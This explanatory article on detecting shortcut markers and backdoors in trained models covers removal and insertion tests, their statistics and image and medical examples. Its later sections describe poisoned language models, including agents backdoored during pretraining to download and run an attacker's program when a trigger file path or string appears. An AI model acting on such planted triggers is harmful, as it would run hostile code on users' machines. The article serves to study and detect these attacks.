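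The marker was easy to learn under these conditions, with a perfect rule and plenty of examples, and each result came from a single training run. In practice, a developer testing a suspect model usually has to make the clean control by deleting the marker from the training data and retraining in the same way. If some marked items have false labels, the developer also needs to correct those labels or discard the items, or the control will learn from the errors.

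### A worked example

In an invented example, a tester has 1,000 favourable reviews that contain the date, and the suspect model calls 980 of them positive. After the tester deletes the date, the model calls 610 of them positive. The four possible outcomes for a review are as follows.

| | Positive after deletion | Negative after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Positive before deletion | 605 | 375 |
| Negative before deletion | 5 | 15 |

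The removal drop is the fall in correct predictions on marked items when the marker is deleted. Here it is 980 − 610 = 370 reviews, or 37 percentage points. To measure how much of this drop could come from deleting any word, the tester restores the date and deletes a random word from each review instead. The model then classifies 972 as positive, a fall of 0.8 points. About 36 points of the drop therefore depend on the date itself.

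The tester also runs a clean control model on the undated versions of the same reviews, and it gets 900 right. The shortfall is how many fewer unmarked reviews the suspect model gets right than the control, which is 900 − 610 = 290 reviews, or 29 percentage points. Better training could have avoided this part of the damage. The other 80 reviews in the removal drop are the difference between the suspect model's score with the date and the control's score without it. Some reviews are too vague or sarcastic for either model to judge from the text, and the suspect model had been relying on the date to label them.

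The shortfall shows whether a model learned the marker in addition to the content or partly in place of it, which the removal drop alone can't show. Suppose a second suspect model also scored 980 with the date but 900 without it. Its removal drop would be 8 points and it would have no shortfall, which means it learned to judge reviews by their content as accurately as the control and uses the date as an extra hint. The first model does have a shortfall, so it learned the date partly in place of the content.

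For the insertion test, the tester takes 1,000 unfavourable reviews without the date, of which the model wrongly classifies 50 as positive. With the date added, it classifies 930 as positive, which is an attack success rate of 93% and a rise in false positives of 88 percentage points. The date is therefore enough to produce a positive answer on nearly every unfavourable review, although only 375 (38%) of the 980 positive answers on favourable reviews depended on it. The other 605 reviews contained enough praise to produce a positive answer without the date.

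The example also shows why the tester has to score each class separately. If the tester pooled the 1,000 dated favourable reviews with the 1,000 dated complaints, the model would get 980 + 70 = 1,050 of 2,000 right with the dates in place and 610 + 950 = 1,560 right with them deleted. Pooled accuracy would rise from 52.5% to 78%, hiding the 37-point drop on favourable reviews.

### Could the difference be chance?

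The usual statistical test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It ignores the reviews whose answer stayed the same. If deletion had no systematic effect, a review that did change would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other. With b answers lost and c gained, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

When there is no real effect, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. In the example it is (375 − 5)² / 380, or about 360, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The size of the effect matters more than the test statistic. From the same counts, the 95% confidence interval for the removal drop is about 34 to 40 points.

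For the random-word control, the totals of 980 and 972 are not enough to run the test. If 9 answers were lost and 1 gained, χ² would be 6.4, which suggests a small real effect. If 14 were lost and 6 gained, the net change would be the same, but χ² would be only 3.2. A tester should report how many answers were lost and how many were gained, not just the difference. A removal test is best done by comparing the two altered copies of each review, one without the date and one without a random word.

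McNemar's test has several versions, which disagree when few answers change. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five tests across 9,595 scenarios. The exact version, which textbooks traditionally recommend for small samples, was so conservative that it often missed real effects. The formula above exceeded its nominal 5% error rate in 29% of the scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The mid-p version never exceeded 5% and detected effects almost as well as the formula. In one of their medical examples, seven of 21 patients changed in one direction and one changed in the other. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.070, the formula gives 0.034 and the mid-p test gives 0.039. A removal test on 21 reviews with the same counts would give the same p-values.

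McNemar's test can also compare two models on the same items. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) notes that in 1998 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich preferred it to a test that treats the two accuracies as independent. In the example, the control got 290 more reviews right than the suspect model. Even if the sets of reviews they got right overlapped as little as the totals allow, the control alone would be right on 390 reviews and the suspect model alone on 100, so χ² would be at least about 172. However, the test doesn't account for variation between training runs. A second control trained from a different random starting point might get 880 or 920 reviews right, so measuring how much the suspect model's shortfall varies requires training several controls.

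Smaller effects require more items. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number needed,

N = (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect and σ² is the variance of the paired differences. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85. Suppose the tester wants to detect a removal drop of 2 points and expects 3% of answers to be lost and 1% gained. Then σ² is 0.04 − 0.02² = 0.0396, and the test needs about 780 marked reviews.

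That calculation assumes that the reviews are independent, which they may not be if many concern the same film. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on a public leaderboard and found that four had gaps too small for the benchmark to resolve reliably. The count rose to six when Kotawala accounted for the tendency of models to get questions on the same subject right or wrong together. Testing many candidate markers also produces false alarms by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of candidates.

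### When deletion makes the input strange

A model's answer can change after a deletion because the marker is gone, or because the edited input is unlike anything in the training data. This isn't a problem if the tester added the marker, because deleting it restores the original review. Deleting a marker that was already in the data may leave a trace. If the website's template prints "Posted on 2014-09-25 by", deleting the date leaves "Posted on by", which probably never appeared in the training data. In an image, a coloured patch covers whatever was behind it, so the tester must fill the hole left by deleting it.

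In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took a network that classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly and replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. Its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs had therefore survived, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

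Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of photographs and tested a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on the results. Its predictions shifted towards classes such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton" because it was responding to the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image covered, its predictions had little to do with what was still visible, and they changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least relevant areas first. A vision transformer avoided most of this, because it processes an image as separate patches and the researchers could omit some instead of blacking them out.

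The way a tester deletes words affects the result, even though words are easier to delete than patches of an image. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) removed random words from texts in five ways and measured how much accuracy two language models lost. Accuracy fell least when they substituted the mask token, a placeholder used in the models' pretraining, or blocked the model's attention to the word. Cutting the word out of the text lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more, and replacing its internal representation with zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more. They removed between 20% and 80% of each text, so deleting a single date from a long review should do much less harm.

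The researchers explain that training gives a model no guidance about inputs missing from its training data. They imagine a model that learns the sentiment of single words. If the mask token replaces the word, the model's output depends on its initial weights and other accidents of training. A removal test on this model would partly measure those accidents.

### Neutral replacements and random deletions

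Instead of leaving a gap, the tester can replace the marker with something unremarkable. Swapping "2014-09-25" for a different date keeps the sentence intact, but if the model responds to dates in general, the test will miss the dependence. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* suggests having a language model fill the gap. Similarly, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes drawing the replacement from the values that the feature usually takes given the rest of the input. But if the date was planted in every favourable review, a model trained on those reviews is likely to put the date back, so the filler should come from a model that has not trained on the suspect data. The tester also has to check that the filler adds no words of praise.

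*UNMASK* automates a version of this. A text generator rewrites each item to remove the suspect feature, and tries again until the rewrite passes a check or it reaches the limit on attempts. By default, it removes all of an item's suspect features together, and *UNMASK* attributes the change to a feature only if the check confirms that the feature is gone.

No replacement is guaranteed to be neutral. Li, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, studied systems in which one language model rewrites retrieved documents and a second, the reader, answers a question from the rewritten text. They tested how much of the benefit of rewriting came from the correct answer simply appearing in the rewritten text. The answer is relevant to the task and so is not a marker, but the test is the same. On one dataset, the result depended on what replaced the answer. With the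 usual mask placeholder, the reader still scored 4.1 points higher than it did with the original documents, which would suggest that rewriting helped in some other way. With four other replacements on the same items, including the word "thing" and a row of symbols, the reader scored 3.3 to 7.8 points lower than with the original documents, so the apparent benefit had come from the placeholder.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiment with a control like the random-word deletion in the worked example. For each text, they masked the answer in one copy and a random stretch of the same length in another. Across twelve combinations of models and datasets, masking the answer cut the score by 37 to 65 points, while masking the random stretch cut it by at most 13 and sometimes raised it slightly. Any general effect of the placeholder is the same in both copies, so subtracting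 one change from the other removes it. They also reran the reader on unchanged texts, and the median difference was zero. The same check is useful for any model whose answers vary between runs.

The result of an insertion test can also depend on where the marker is placed. When Li and colleagues put the correct answer at the start of texts that lacked it, the reader's score rose in ten of the twelve combinations, but inserting it in the middle lowered the score in nine of them. A tester who adds a marker in the wrong place could therefore mistakenly conclude that the model ignores it. The matching control is to add a random word of the same length in the same place.

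### Whether to retrain after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy called remove and retrain. The tester removes the feature from both the training and test data, trains a new model from scratch and measures its accuracy. The edited test inputs then resemble the data the model was trained on. The researchers trained five networks for each setting to average out random differences between runs.

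They acknowledged that the retrained model is not the one under suspicion, and that accuracy may not fall if another feature carries the same information. For instance, if every favourable review contained both a date and a formatting tag, a model retrained without the date would learn the tag instead.

Hase and colleagues considered the first limit decisive for explaining a particular model. If a model's answer changes when a word is removed, the removal caused the change in that model, however a different model behaves. Their remedy also changes the training, but it uses the same model for the task and the test. During the original training, they also gave the model a copy of every item with at least half of its words removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but made the model up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. It also nearly eliminated the differences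 between ways of removing words. The remedy has to be applied during training, so it doesn't help someone who has received a finished model.

Retraining can also introduce a new shortcut. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, removed the pixels that salience methods marked as important, then trained a network on only the shape of the removed area. It identified the image's class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. The same could easily happen with a marker. If a developer blacks out a coloured corner patch that appears only in pictures of horses, the black square becomes a perfect marker for horses, and the retrained model will learn it. Blacking out the same corner in every picture prevents this.

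Rong and colleagues filled each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removed area hard to detect. Retraining then made little difference. The rankings of salience methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 when the gaps were filled with a fixed colour. Skipping retraining cut computing time by about 99%. Jain and colleagues likewise found retraining important for convolutional networks but unnecessary for vision transformers that could leave patches out.

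Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a problem that affects both methods. On photographs of birds, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when half the pixels were erased at random, but only 28% when the erased half was a single randomly placed rectangle. Neither choice of pixels depended on what the original model had learned, so a control for a coloured patch should match its shape as well as its size.

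Most of this debate is about how to rank salience methods. For a suspected marker, the removal test and retraining are both useful because they answer different questions. Deleting the marker at test time shows whether the existing model relies on it. Retraining without the marker shows how well a model can do from the remaining content, so the retrained model serves as the clean control. In the worked example, accuracy on the favourable reviews falls from 98% to 90% after retraining, and a developer who ran only that test might decide that the date hardly mattered. But the model already in use gets only 61% of those reviews right once the date is deleted.

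## What has removing a marker shown in experiments and in real datasets?

Mateos Salles and colleagues tested language models with 22 million to 24 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They planted tokens in one class of a labelled text collection, fine-tuned a model on it, and measured the model's accuracy on two versions of the test data, one with tokens planted the same way and one without. They used four collections, which were IMDB film reviews, financial texts with three classes, five-choice questions from CommonSenseQA, and short biographies each labelled with one of 28 occupations.

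The researchers marked 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the items in the chosen class. Under light marking, each marked item received one token. Under heavy marking, it received tokens equal to 10% of its length. The markers were dates, country names or HTML tags. They usually differed from item to item, so a model could learn to respond to dates in general. Placing the markers at the beginning, at the end or at random made little difference.

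In an insertion test, the researchers added one date to every unfavourable review in the training data, then added a date to all 25,000 test reviews. The model classified 24,686 of them as unfavourable. Half of the test reviews are favourable, so it misclassified at least 12,186 of those 12,500, an attack success rate of at least 97.5%. When the dates were in the favourable training reviews instead, the model classified 24,488 test reviews as favourable. A model trained without dates split the reviews 14,003 to 10,997. Adding one date therefore determined nearly every label, but this test doesn't measure how well the model classifies reviews without a date.

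### The gap between marked and unmarked test data

Most of the models in these experiments learned through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. LoRA replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + BA, where A has only r rows and B only r columns, and r is the adapter's rank. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, a rank-64 adapter 128,000 and a rank-1 adapter 2,000. In effect, A measures r features of the layer's input, and B turns those measurements into changes in its output. A rank-1 adapter can therefore measure only one feature in each matrix it modifies.

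The table below gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the marked and unmarked IMDB test sets after heavy marking of half of one class. Accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The last column is for full fine-tuning, for which Mateos Salles doesn't specify the level of marking.

| Model | Parameters | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
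| Snowflake Arctic-embed-xs | 22 million | 20.14 | 8.26 | 7.71 | 6.97 | 4.61 |
| OpenELM-270M | 270 million | 18.51 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| Snowflake Arctic-embed-l | 335 million | 11.61 | 4.59 | 4.32 | 4.02 | 4.31 |
| OpenELM-3B | 3 billion | 8.64 | 2.03 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 14.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 1.38 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 6.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 | – |

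Larger models mostly have smaller gaps, but a separate run with Mistral-Small, which has 24 billion parameters, produced a gap of 12.3 points. The weakness also appears after full fine-tuning, which gave the two models with 3 billion parameters much larger gaps than LoRA at rank 16 or above did.

These gaps understate how many answers depended on the dates, because most test items never had a date. If the researchers marked the test data like the training data, half of one class, or a quarter of the film reviews, had dates. The removal drop, which counts only the marked items, would then be four times the gap. That makes it about 81 points at rank 1 and 28 at rank 64 for the smallest model, 49 for Mistral-Small, and just under 4 for Llama-3-8B at rank 1.

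With K classes, the gap is multiplied by 2K to get the removal drop, so a small gap can mean a large drop when there are many classes. Arctic-embed-l had a gap of only 0.91 points on the biographies at rank 64. With 28 classes, that corresponds to a removal drop of about 51 points, much larger than the same model's drop on film reviews. On CommonSenseQA, the largest possible gap is about 10 points, and the smallest model had a gap of 10.04 at ranks 16 and 32. The gap is slightly above 10 because slightly more than half of the class must have received a token. The model therefore got essentially every marked question right with the token and wrong without it.

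### Is the gap a gain or a loss?

As in the worked example above, a removal drop combines the shortfall with a gain on items that a clean control would get wrong. Mateos Salles and colleagues call the gap "accuracy degradation", which suggests a loss, but their tables don't give a clean control's accuracy, so the gap could also be a gain.

Under light marking, the gap widens mainly because accuracy on marked reviews rises. When the researchers increased the rank for the smallest model on IMDB, its accuracy rose sharply on marked reviews and stayed mostly flat on unmarked ones. A similar gain is plausible for the larger Arctic model, whose accuracy at rank 64 dropped by about 14 points when the one date in each review was removed. According to the thesis by Mateos Salles, the same model misjudged 14% of the short reviews in another film collection after training on unmarked text. The two collections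 differ, but the similar figures make it plausible that the date mostly helped with reviews the model would otherwise have got wrong.

Heavy marking at rank 1 caused a real loss on film reviews, where the smallest model's accuracy dropped 81 points when the marker was removed. Even a control that guessed at random would get half of the marked reviews right, so the gain could be at most 50 points and the loss at least 31. Mistral-Small's drop of 49 points is probably mostly a loss too, since a model of that size should judge far more than half of favourable film reviews correctly after clean training. On CommonSenseQA, however, if a clean control of the smallest size could only guess among the five answers, it would get 20% of the marked questions right, and about 80 of the 100 points in the drop would be a gain.

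The small gaps for Llama-3-8B are harder to interpret. A model that classifies nearly all reviews correctly without a date will have a small removal drop, even if adding the date to a complaint would change its answer. Only an insertion test would show whether it does.

Averaging accuracy across the classes can also hide a loss. A model that treats a missing date as evidence against the marked class will get fewer undated items of that class right but more items of the other class. The researchers' finding that accuracy stayed flat under light marking would be stronger with separate figures for each class.

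### Why rank has opposite effects

The researchers concluded that a higher rank makes a model rely more on a light marker and less on a heavy one. The gaps for Arctic-embed-l on IMDB mostly follow this pattern.

| Marker | Light, rank 1 | Light, rank 64 | Heavy, rank 1 | Heavy, rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 4.21 | 3.62 | 11.54 | 3.95 |
| Country names | 0.67 | 3.00 | 8.25 | 3.92 |
| HTML tags | 0.74 | 2.84 | 9.91 | 4.26 |

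On film reviews, a higher rank reduced the gap for all three markers under heavy marking. Under light marking, it raised the gap for country names and HTML tags but slightly lowered it for dates. On the biographies, under heavy marking, the gap grew with rank for three of the four models. Some of the rank-1 gaps there were close to zero, perhaps only because the models had learned very little of the 28-class task.

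Mateos Salles explains the pattern with a simplified model. A frozen network turns each text x into a list of numbers φ(x), and a marker adds the same change to that list every time:

φ(marked x) = φ(x) + αψ,

where ψ is the direction of the change and α its strength. A linear classifier with weights w for a class then gives that class a score of w · φ(x), so the marker changes the score by α(w · ψ). Before fine-tuning, w · ψ is assumed to be about zero because the original model has no reason to connect dates with opinions. The adapter must therefore create the whole effect.

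An adapter of rank r can change w only within a space of r dimensions. In this account, the length of a feature's direction after projection onto this space measures how well the space can represent the feature. Since the marker always pushes in the same direction, one dimension is almost enough to represent it. Praise takes many forms and needs more dimensions, so a higher rank mainly improves the representation of content.

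How the adapter uses its extra dimensions depends on what remains to be learned. One assumption of this account is that, in the light case, the marker alone brings the training error close to its minimum. If so, a higher rank only lets the model use the shortcut more cleanly. In the heavy case, the model learns the marker so early that the remaining error soon comes from content, and a higher-rank adapter can use its extra dimensions to reduce that error.

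The thesis presents this as a consistent set of assumptions, not a proof, and the assumption about light marking is doubtful. In the main comparisons, the researchers marked half of one class under both light and heavy marking. A rule that used only the date would get 75% of the film reviews right in either case, because the undated half of the marked class would look like the other class. Since the date alone can't bring the error close to zero, the model can still reduce its error by learning content under both light and heavy marking.

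The formula for the balance between the two features doesn't produce the reversal by itself either. In the thesis, the pull of content relative to that of the marker is proportional to

a_u(r) / (αp),

where a_u(r) is how well an adapter of rank r can represent content and p is the share of training items with the marker. This ratio rises with rank whether α is large or small. It is also higher for a weak marker, so on its own it would predict that a higher rank always helps.

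Training time offers another explanation. With a rank-1 adapter, the smallest model had a gap of 20.14 points after 500 training steps, 6.95 after 5,000 and 5.27 after 30,000. With a rank-64 adapter, the gap fell from 6.97 points after 500 steps to 4.34 after 30,000. The rank-1 adapter therefore had a smaller gap after 30,000 steps than the rank-64 adapter had after 500, so having one dimension per matrix did not prevent it from learning content, though it may have needed more training to do so.

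This would also account for the reversal. A single country name in a long review is a faint signal, so a slow-learning adapter may barely learn it, while a faster one learns both the name and the content. Twenty country names are much easier to detect, so the slow adapter learns them first and has learned little about praise when training stops. In the table above, the gaps at rank 64 are all between 2.8 and 4.3 points, as expected if light and heavy marking led to similar models once they had learned enough. A proper test would compare adapters of different ranks after each had stopped improving.

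*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also found that the effect of rank depends on the attack. Raising LoRA's rank made backdoors more effective and made untargeted poisoning, which aims to lower accuracy in general, less effective. LoRA resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning did, but it was more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning.

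Their explanation concerns how strongly training on one item affects the model's output on another. They showed that in a very wide network, a low-rank adapter restricts these effects, while an adapter with full rank and suitable starting values does not. A more restricted model has less capacity to learn a special rule for a trigger, but it also has a simpler boundary between the classes, which noisy data can distort more easily. Their backdoor result agrees with the light-marking pattern and with the large gaps in the two 3-billion-parameter models after full fine-tuning. But their untargeted attacks are not the same as heavy marking, so they don't confirm the heavy-marking half of the pattern.

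### Patches in image-text models

In the thesis, Mateos Salles also tests CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. One experiment fine-tuned only the part of CLIP that processes images to classify photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, such as birds and ships. Each class had its own coloured patch. The gap was between 2.9 and 4.0 points when 75% of the training images carried their class's patch, and 89.4 points at rank 16 when all of them did.

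Since accuracy on the marked images can't exceed 100%, this model got at most 10.6% of the unmarked images right, and guessing would give 10%. CLIP can normally classify most of these photographs, so the gap comes almost entirely from lost accuracy on unmarked images. The jump between 75% and 100% fits the two-weight model described earlier, in which unmarked items with the same label make the model learn content. Training only a new output layer on top of the frozen image half gave a gap of 16.7 points, far smaller than the gap with LoRA.

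Fine-tuning all of CLIP with its usual matching task generally produced a gap of less than a tenth of a point, even when every image in the chosen class had a patch. With the same marking, fine-tuning only the image half had produced a gap of about 10 points, the largest possible. The thesis attributes the difference to the captions. A caption such as "An image of a ship" doesn't mention a patch, so it serves as a fixed anchor, and training penalises any change that moves the image's representation away from it.

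That reasoning is incomplete, because a patch that appears only on ships also predicts the correct caption, so moving patched images towards the ship caption would also reduce the training error. Another possible reason is that CLIP could already match most of the images with their captions, so learning the patch would have reduced the error very little. In that case the protection would come from the earlier training and might not extend to images that CLIP matches poorly. The experiments covered only one version of CLIP and one image collection.

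In-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, didn't create the shortcut either. The thesis tested Phi-3.5-vision-instruct, a model that answers questions about images, using prompts that contained images with patches and captions with matching tokens. Adding the corresponding patch to a new image tended to make the answer worse. The patches were distracting even when the examples in the prompt were clean, and adding them to the new images then lowered accuracy by up to 6 points.

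### Unlearnable images

An older line of work used markers to ruin a model's accuracy on purpose. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted to let people publish photographs that others couldn't use to train a model without permission. They left the labels alone and added noise to every training image, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice.

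The noise reduces the training error instead of increasing it. The researchers alternated between training a network and adjusting the noise to bring the network's predictions closer to the correct labels. A new network trained on the noisy images can reach a low error by using the noise, so it learns little from the objects in them. Ordinary test images don't contain the noise, so any normal test measures how the network performs with the marker removed.

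On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network trained on clean images classified about 95% of ordinary test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 19.93% when each training image had its own noise pattern, and to 16.42% when all the images in a class shared one pattern. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, training with shared patterns lowered another network's accuracy from 79.68% to 2.70%. These drops are measured against training on clean data, unlike the gaps in the film-review experiments.

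The effect nearly disappeared when some training images had no added noise. With noise on 80% of the training images, ResNet-18 classified about 87% of the ordinary test images correctly. Training on only the clean 20% gave 84.3%, so the noisy images helped little but did no harm. Only an insertion test would show whether the network still responded to the noise.

Marking a whole class had a much more concentrated effect. When only the bird pictures contained noise, the network misclassified almost all ordinary birds but did about as well as before on the other classes. The same happened with faces when Huang and colleagues added noise to the photographs of 50 people in a training set that also had clean photographs of 10,525 others. The trained model recognised the 50 people in 16% of their ordinary photographs, compared with 86% for the other people. Average accuracy over everyone would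 barely have changed.

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2022), Yu, Zhang and colleagues investigated why this kind of noise works. An availability attack is poisoning that makes a model useless on new data. The researchers took the noise patterns from five versions of such attacks, gave each pattern the label of its image, and trained a linear model on the patterns alone. It fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the patterns, but only 49.9% of the clean images. Even when every image had its own pattern, the patterns were easy to sort by class, although Huang and colleagues had thought that such patterns had no explicit link to the label.

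Yu and colleagues tested whether such simple patterns were enough by generating random ones that a linear model could separate, without using a network to design them. These worked as well as the existing attacks and took seconds to make for ImageNet, while recent methods needed dozens of hours. A shortcut can therefore be effective without being visible or tailored to the model that will learn it.

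More training doesn't always help a model recover from a marker. Huang and colleagues found that when each class had its own random noise, the network first learned something useful about the images, but after about 15 passes through the data it lost most of its accuracy on ordinary images. In the film-review experiments, longer training reduced the gap. The results probably differ because half of the reviews in the marked class had no dates, so the model could keep reducing its error by learning content.

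### Surgical ink and scale bars

Markers can have the same effect even when nobody plants them. Doctors often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it, so a classifier trained on their photographs may learn to associate the ink with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), a study led by Julia Winkler at the University of Heidelberg, tested this on a classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe.

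The study compared images of 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles without ink, with ink, and with the ink cropped out. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the classifier detects, and specificity is the share of harmless moles that it labels harmless.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmless moles called melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 |
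| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 |

Ink added 41 false alarms among the harmless moles. Even if the 17 moles misjudged without ink were all different from the 58 misjudged with it, McNemar's statistic would be about 22, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Among the melanomas, ink made a net difference of only one result. A tester who compared only melanomas with and without ink would have found almost no effect, because the classifier could recognise nearly all of them from their appearance.

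The classifier still used the appearance of the skin. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless mole, fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 when the images contained ink. The ink mainly raised the scores of harmless moles, pushing many over the threshold for melanoma, but melanomas still tended to score higher. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019) quotes Winkler's conclusion that the markings "significantly interfered" with the correct diagnosis of moles.

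Cropping out the ink left fewer false alarms than there were in the images that never had ink, probably because cropping also removed surrounding skin and made the mole fill more of the picture. The fall from 58 false alarms to 3 therefore overstates the effect of the ink. Cropping the ink-free images in the same way would have controlled for this.

The same group later added scale bars, the small rulers that some cameras print on an image, to pictures of skin lesions. According to the summary in Physician's Weekly, four kinds of scale bar reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, and none significantly changed sensitivity. At 0%, the classifier called every harmless mole a melanoma. The researchers advised doctors to keep scale bars out of images meant for such classifiers unless the developer had specifically guarded against the effect.

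## Can a model pass the removal test and still obey the marker?

A model can classify every review correctly after a tester deletes the date, and still label any complaint favourable when someone adds the date. The skin-lesion classifier came close to this pattern by accident. Ink hardly affected its results on melanomas but made it misclassify harmless moles.

An attacker who plants a backdoor produces the same pattern by mixing marked and unmarked reviews in the training data. Suppose the attacker adds the date to 25 of the 500 complaints and relabels them "positive". The other 975 reviews are unmarked and correctly labeled, so a model that fits them must learn to tell praise from complaint. To fit the 25 marked complaints as well, it learns that the date means "positive". The unmarked complaints strengthen that rule, as in the homeopathic-learning experiments.

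An ordinary test did not reveal the poisoning in Raghuram and colleagues' film-review model. The model classified 90.61% of the unmarked test reviews correctly, compared with 90.66% for a clean control, a difference of one review out of 1,820. When negative reviews ended with the phrase "tell me seriously", it called 99.2% of them positive, compared with 9.9% for the control. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a similar result for a small language model trained to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The poisoned version still gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, but it nearly always agrees with the user's wrong suggestion if the prompt begins with a certain two-word phrase.

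### Why better models have smaller removal drops

The more accurate a model is on unmarked data, the smaller the drop a removal test can show, and the more errors inserting the marker can cause. Suppose a model classifies a share *a* of the unmarked reviews in each class correctly. Deleting the date from favourable reviews can lower its accuracy on them by at most 1 − *a*, because it can still classify a share *a* of them correctly from the text. Adding the date to complaints can turn up to *a* of them from right to wrong. If the model's accuracy is 90%, removing the date can lower it by at most 10 percentage points, while inserting the date can lower it by up to 90.

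A tester who measures probabilities instead of answers can still miss the marker's effect. Suppose a model adds up evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative". Praise contributes 5, a complaint contributes −5 and the date contributes 10. Deleting the date from a favourable review lowers the log-odds from 15 to 5, but the probability of "positive" only falls from almost 100% to 99.3%. Adding the date to a complaint raises that probability from 0.7% to 99.3%. The log-odds shift by 10 in both cases, so a tester with access to precise probabilities should convert them to log-odds before comparing them. But real networks don't simply add up evidence, so a small shift in log-odds on favourable reviews doesn't rule out a large one on complaints.

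Deleting the marker exposes a backdoor if the tester starts with inputs on which the marker causes a wrong output. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses paired prompts to study models that generate text by filling in masked words. Each set has 100 prompts containing a trigger word and the same 100 prompts without it. In one group of these backdoors, every trigger worked on at least 87% of prompts. But a tester can only build such pairs by inserting a known trigger or by catching an attack in progress. So on complaints, the removal test makes the same comparison as the insertion test, but starts from the input with the marker.

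### A backdoor planted in pretraining

A large gap between behaviour with and without a trigger matters most in agents, which are language models that take actions such as running commands on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge general collection of text. They then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker.

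The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur in a user's own request. The main success rate reported for the largest model is 92.7%, but this counts a prompt as a success if the command appears in at least one of 32 sampled answers. The researchers chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The table gives this rate and the share of single answers that contain the command, both for the more effective of the two kinds of poisoned text and averaged over three training runs.

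| Parameters | File path, at least 1 of 32 | File path, single answer | Rare string, at least 1 of 32 | Rare string, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The largest model therefore obeyed the file path in about half of its answers and the rare string in about 1.8%. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success, 32 tries would produce at least one success for 44% of prompts, since 1 − 0.982³² is 0.44. Only 10.5% of prompts had at least one, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts.

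Because of this clustering, a tester is more likely to find a weak backdoor by sampling many prompts once each than by sampling one prompt many times. Sampling 32 different prompts would reveal the rare-string backdoor with a probability of 44%, compared with 10.5% for sampling one prompt 32 times. A test with 20 different prompts would miss it 70% of the time, and about 165 are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures are averages across training runs, in which the rate per answer ranged from 0.2% to 4.0%. In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the rate was 0.07% per answer, so a tester would need about 4,300 prompts for the same 95% chance.

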